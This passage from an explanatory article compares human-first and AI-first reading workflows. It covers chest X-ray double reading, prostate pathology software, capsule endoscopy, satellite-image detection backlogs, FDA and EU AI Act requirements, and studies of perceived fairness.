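An AI check can also run after the radiologist has signed the report, so it can't influence the first judgement. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial service of this kind on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for abnormalities in the images, another extracted the findings from the written reports, and the system flagged abnormalities that seemed to be missing from the reports. The researchers ran the check retrospectively on X-rays from 2018, 2021 and 2022, so they tested the service on routine cases but not in routine use.

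The system flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21%. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed them all and judged that 47 had a missed finding that mattered. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. The confirmed findings were 25 lung nodules or masses, six collapsed lungs and four areas of dense lung tissue.

Only one flag in 151 therefore led to a confirmed finding, a much lower yield than in the German programme. But most flags were so obviously wrong that the vendor's radiologist needed only about three seconds for each. The whole review took under five hours, or less than nine minutes per confirmed finding. Many hospitals would probably accept that workload, particularly as the reviewer could work through the flags in batches without interrupting anyone.

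At three seconds per X-ray, the reviewer may also have dismissed some real findings, and nobody rechecked the 5,242 rejected flags. The 0.1% therefore measures only the mistakes that the whole process caught, and the radiologists may have made more. The reviewer didn't have the patients' earlier images, and the hospitals rejected three of the 47 findings because they were already known and had not changed.

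The timing of the check would matter in routine use. A check within an hour could help a patient with a collapsed lung, while one at the end of the month would mainly help the hospital learn from its mistakes.

### A pathologist's diagnosis before the AI's

Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, looks for cancer in digital images of prostate tissue. The FDA's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, describes a human-first workflow in which the pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before activating the software. If the pathologist has chosen "no cancer" or "defer" and the software finds a suspicious area, it marks the most suspicious spot and prompts the pathologist to look again. The official US device record, AccessGUDID's *Paige Prostate* (2021), also places the software's output after the pathologist's "initial diagnostic review".

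The FDA's documents therefore require pathologists to decide first, but it is less clear that they require them to record that decision. The decision summary describes pathologists entering both answers in a form, but only for the study that supported the authorisation. In routine use, the order seems to depend partly on pathologists making up their minds before they activate the software.

That study was a controlled reader experiment. FDA figures show that its 16 pathologists detected cancer on 7.3% more of the cancer slides with the software. According to the decision summary, the benefit to patients would probably be much smaller, because most patients have several tissue samples and a cancer missed in one may be visible in another.

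Galen Second Read, a newer product that the FDA cleared in January 2025, can be used only on cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign, according to the clearance documents on Innolitics. It flags slides in those cases, and the pathologist then changes the diagnosis, rejects the flag or asks for more information.

The German safety net, the chest X-ray check and both pathology products all prompt people to add findings they may have missed. None prompts them to reconsider findings that they reported and the AI did not, although such findings were the more common problem among the veterinary radiologists.

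### AI-first reading of capsule videos

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that films the small bowel. *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool* (2026) notes that the videos take a long time to review, which may affect how many lesions even experts detect. An AI can mark suspected lesions in the video or select the frames that seem to show them, which makes the reading AI-first.

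Three recent studies compared AI-assisted reading with conventional reading. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) covers 242 consecutive patients at two British centres. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) used 249 older videos from six hospitals. The third is an international study by Saraiva and colleagues, described in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026).

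| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two British centres | Patients with positive findings | 80.2% | 83.6% | 38.1 to 18.3 minutes |
| Six hospitals | Lesions found | 86.4% | 98.8% | 17.9 to 13.7 minutes |
| Saraiva and colleagues | Lesion detection rate | 76.3% | 96.1% | 3.4 minutes with AI |

Readers who finish in 3.4 minutes can hardly be watching a whole video, so they are probably looking mainly at what the AI has selected, which is close to the first-reader approach. In the six-hospital study, the AI drew boxes on the video instead. This saved only about a quarter of the time, but readers could still notice lesions the AI had not boxed. The AI also marked anything it was at least 10% confident about, much like the "zealous" face detector.

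The studies disagree about false alarms. In the British study, specificity rose from 85.3% to 96.5% with AI, while sensitivity fell slightly from 96.5% to 95.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the higher share of positive findings, so the two measures probably count different things. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026) cites pooled results in which reading with AI had higher sensitivity than conventional reading (92.4% compared with 86.0%) but much lower specificity (53.7% compared with 99.8%).

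None of these comparisons had a human-first group. In a human-first workflow, someone would have to watch the whole capsule video before seeing the AI's marks, which would use up most of the time that AI saves. The results are good evidence that AI-first reading can be faster and find more lesions than unaided reading, but they can't show whether it finds more than human-first reading would. The benefits for patients are also uncertain, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding* (2025), a systematic review that looked for effects on outcomes such as transfusions and repeat bleeding.

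### More detections than analysts can check

At an industry event in July 2026, Gina Hurtado, a programme manager at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, said that current models are very good at detecting objects in images, but that organisations generate far more detections than analysts can validate. The *Mission Focus* summary by USGIF, the industry body that organised the event, gives no figures, so the size of the backlog is unknown.

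A human-first workflow would hardly solve this problem, because analysts who can't check every detection can't search every image either. Hurtado proposed having a second model check the first one's detections, so that analysts review only the higher-confidence detections.

This would shorten the queue but would probably also remove some real targets from it. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 50 targets, the AI marked 45 images with a target and about 497 without one. Suppose a second model passes on 90% of the correct marks and 20% of the false ones. Analysts would have about 140 images to check instead of 540, but they could find at most about 40 of the 50 targets. If the second model tends to make the first model's mistakes, it will also pass on more of the false marks.

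The proposal also differs from selective automation, in which people handle the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Here analysts would see the models' highest-confidence detections, and nobody would routinely look at the rest. An agency could measure what it was missing by having analysts check a random sample of the discarded detections and of the images with no detections.

### What regulators specify

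The FDA recognises both orders for software that marks radiology images, and it prescribes neither. Its nonbinding 2022 guidance describes how to test each one. To test software as a second reader, clinicians read each case alone and then see the software's output, often in the same session. To test it as a concurrent reader, they read each case alone in one session and with the software in another, at least four weeks apart.

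These designs can make second-reader software look better, because any benefit of looking at a case twice adds to the software's measured benefit only in the second-reader test. A buyer comparing the test results of two products could therefore think one is better when the difference comes from the test method. The guidance also suggests that second-reader software could be compared with double reading by two clinicians, which would be a harder test.

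The manufacturer proposes whether the clinician or the AI goes first. A companion FDA guidance recommends that companies describe when in the workflow clinicians should use their device. The rule for pathology software, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires labels to state that the software is an adjunct, for use alongside a complete standard evaluation of the slide, but doesn't specify which comes first. Paige Prostate is human-first because its approved instructions specify that order, and another company could presumably seek approval for an AI-first product under the same rule.

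Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not specify whether they should see that output before or after making their own judgement. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning, but Kunar and Watson found that a mild warning about an AI's marks had no effect.

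The Act comes closer to setting an order for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so the system's answer comes first and the two human checks are the safeguard.

### Which order seems fair

The order can also matter to the people a decision affects, such as applicants for promotion. *Who Leads the Dance?* (Ling, Shao and Cai, 2026) reports three online experiments on financial investment, consumer recommendations and promotion at work. Participants considered both the process and the outcome fairer when the AI acted before the human, and they were more satisfied with the process. This preference was stronger when the outcome was unfavourable and when participants thought the AI was less capable.

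This seems to favour AI-first workflows, but participants may have cared more about who acted last. If a person acts first and an AI second, the AI may appear to make the final decision. People who have just received bad news from an AI they consider weak have good reason to want a human to review it. In a human-first workflow as defined here, the person sees the AI's output and still makes the final decision, so the people affected might consider the workflow just as fair if they knew this. An organisation that uses a human-first workflow could test this by telling some applicants only that a person and an AI assessed their case, and others that the person also made the final decision.
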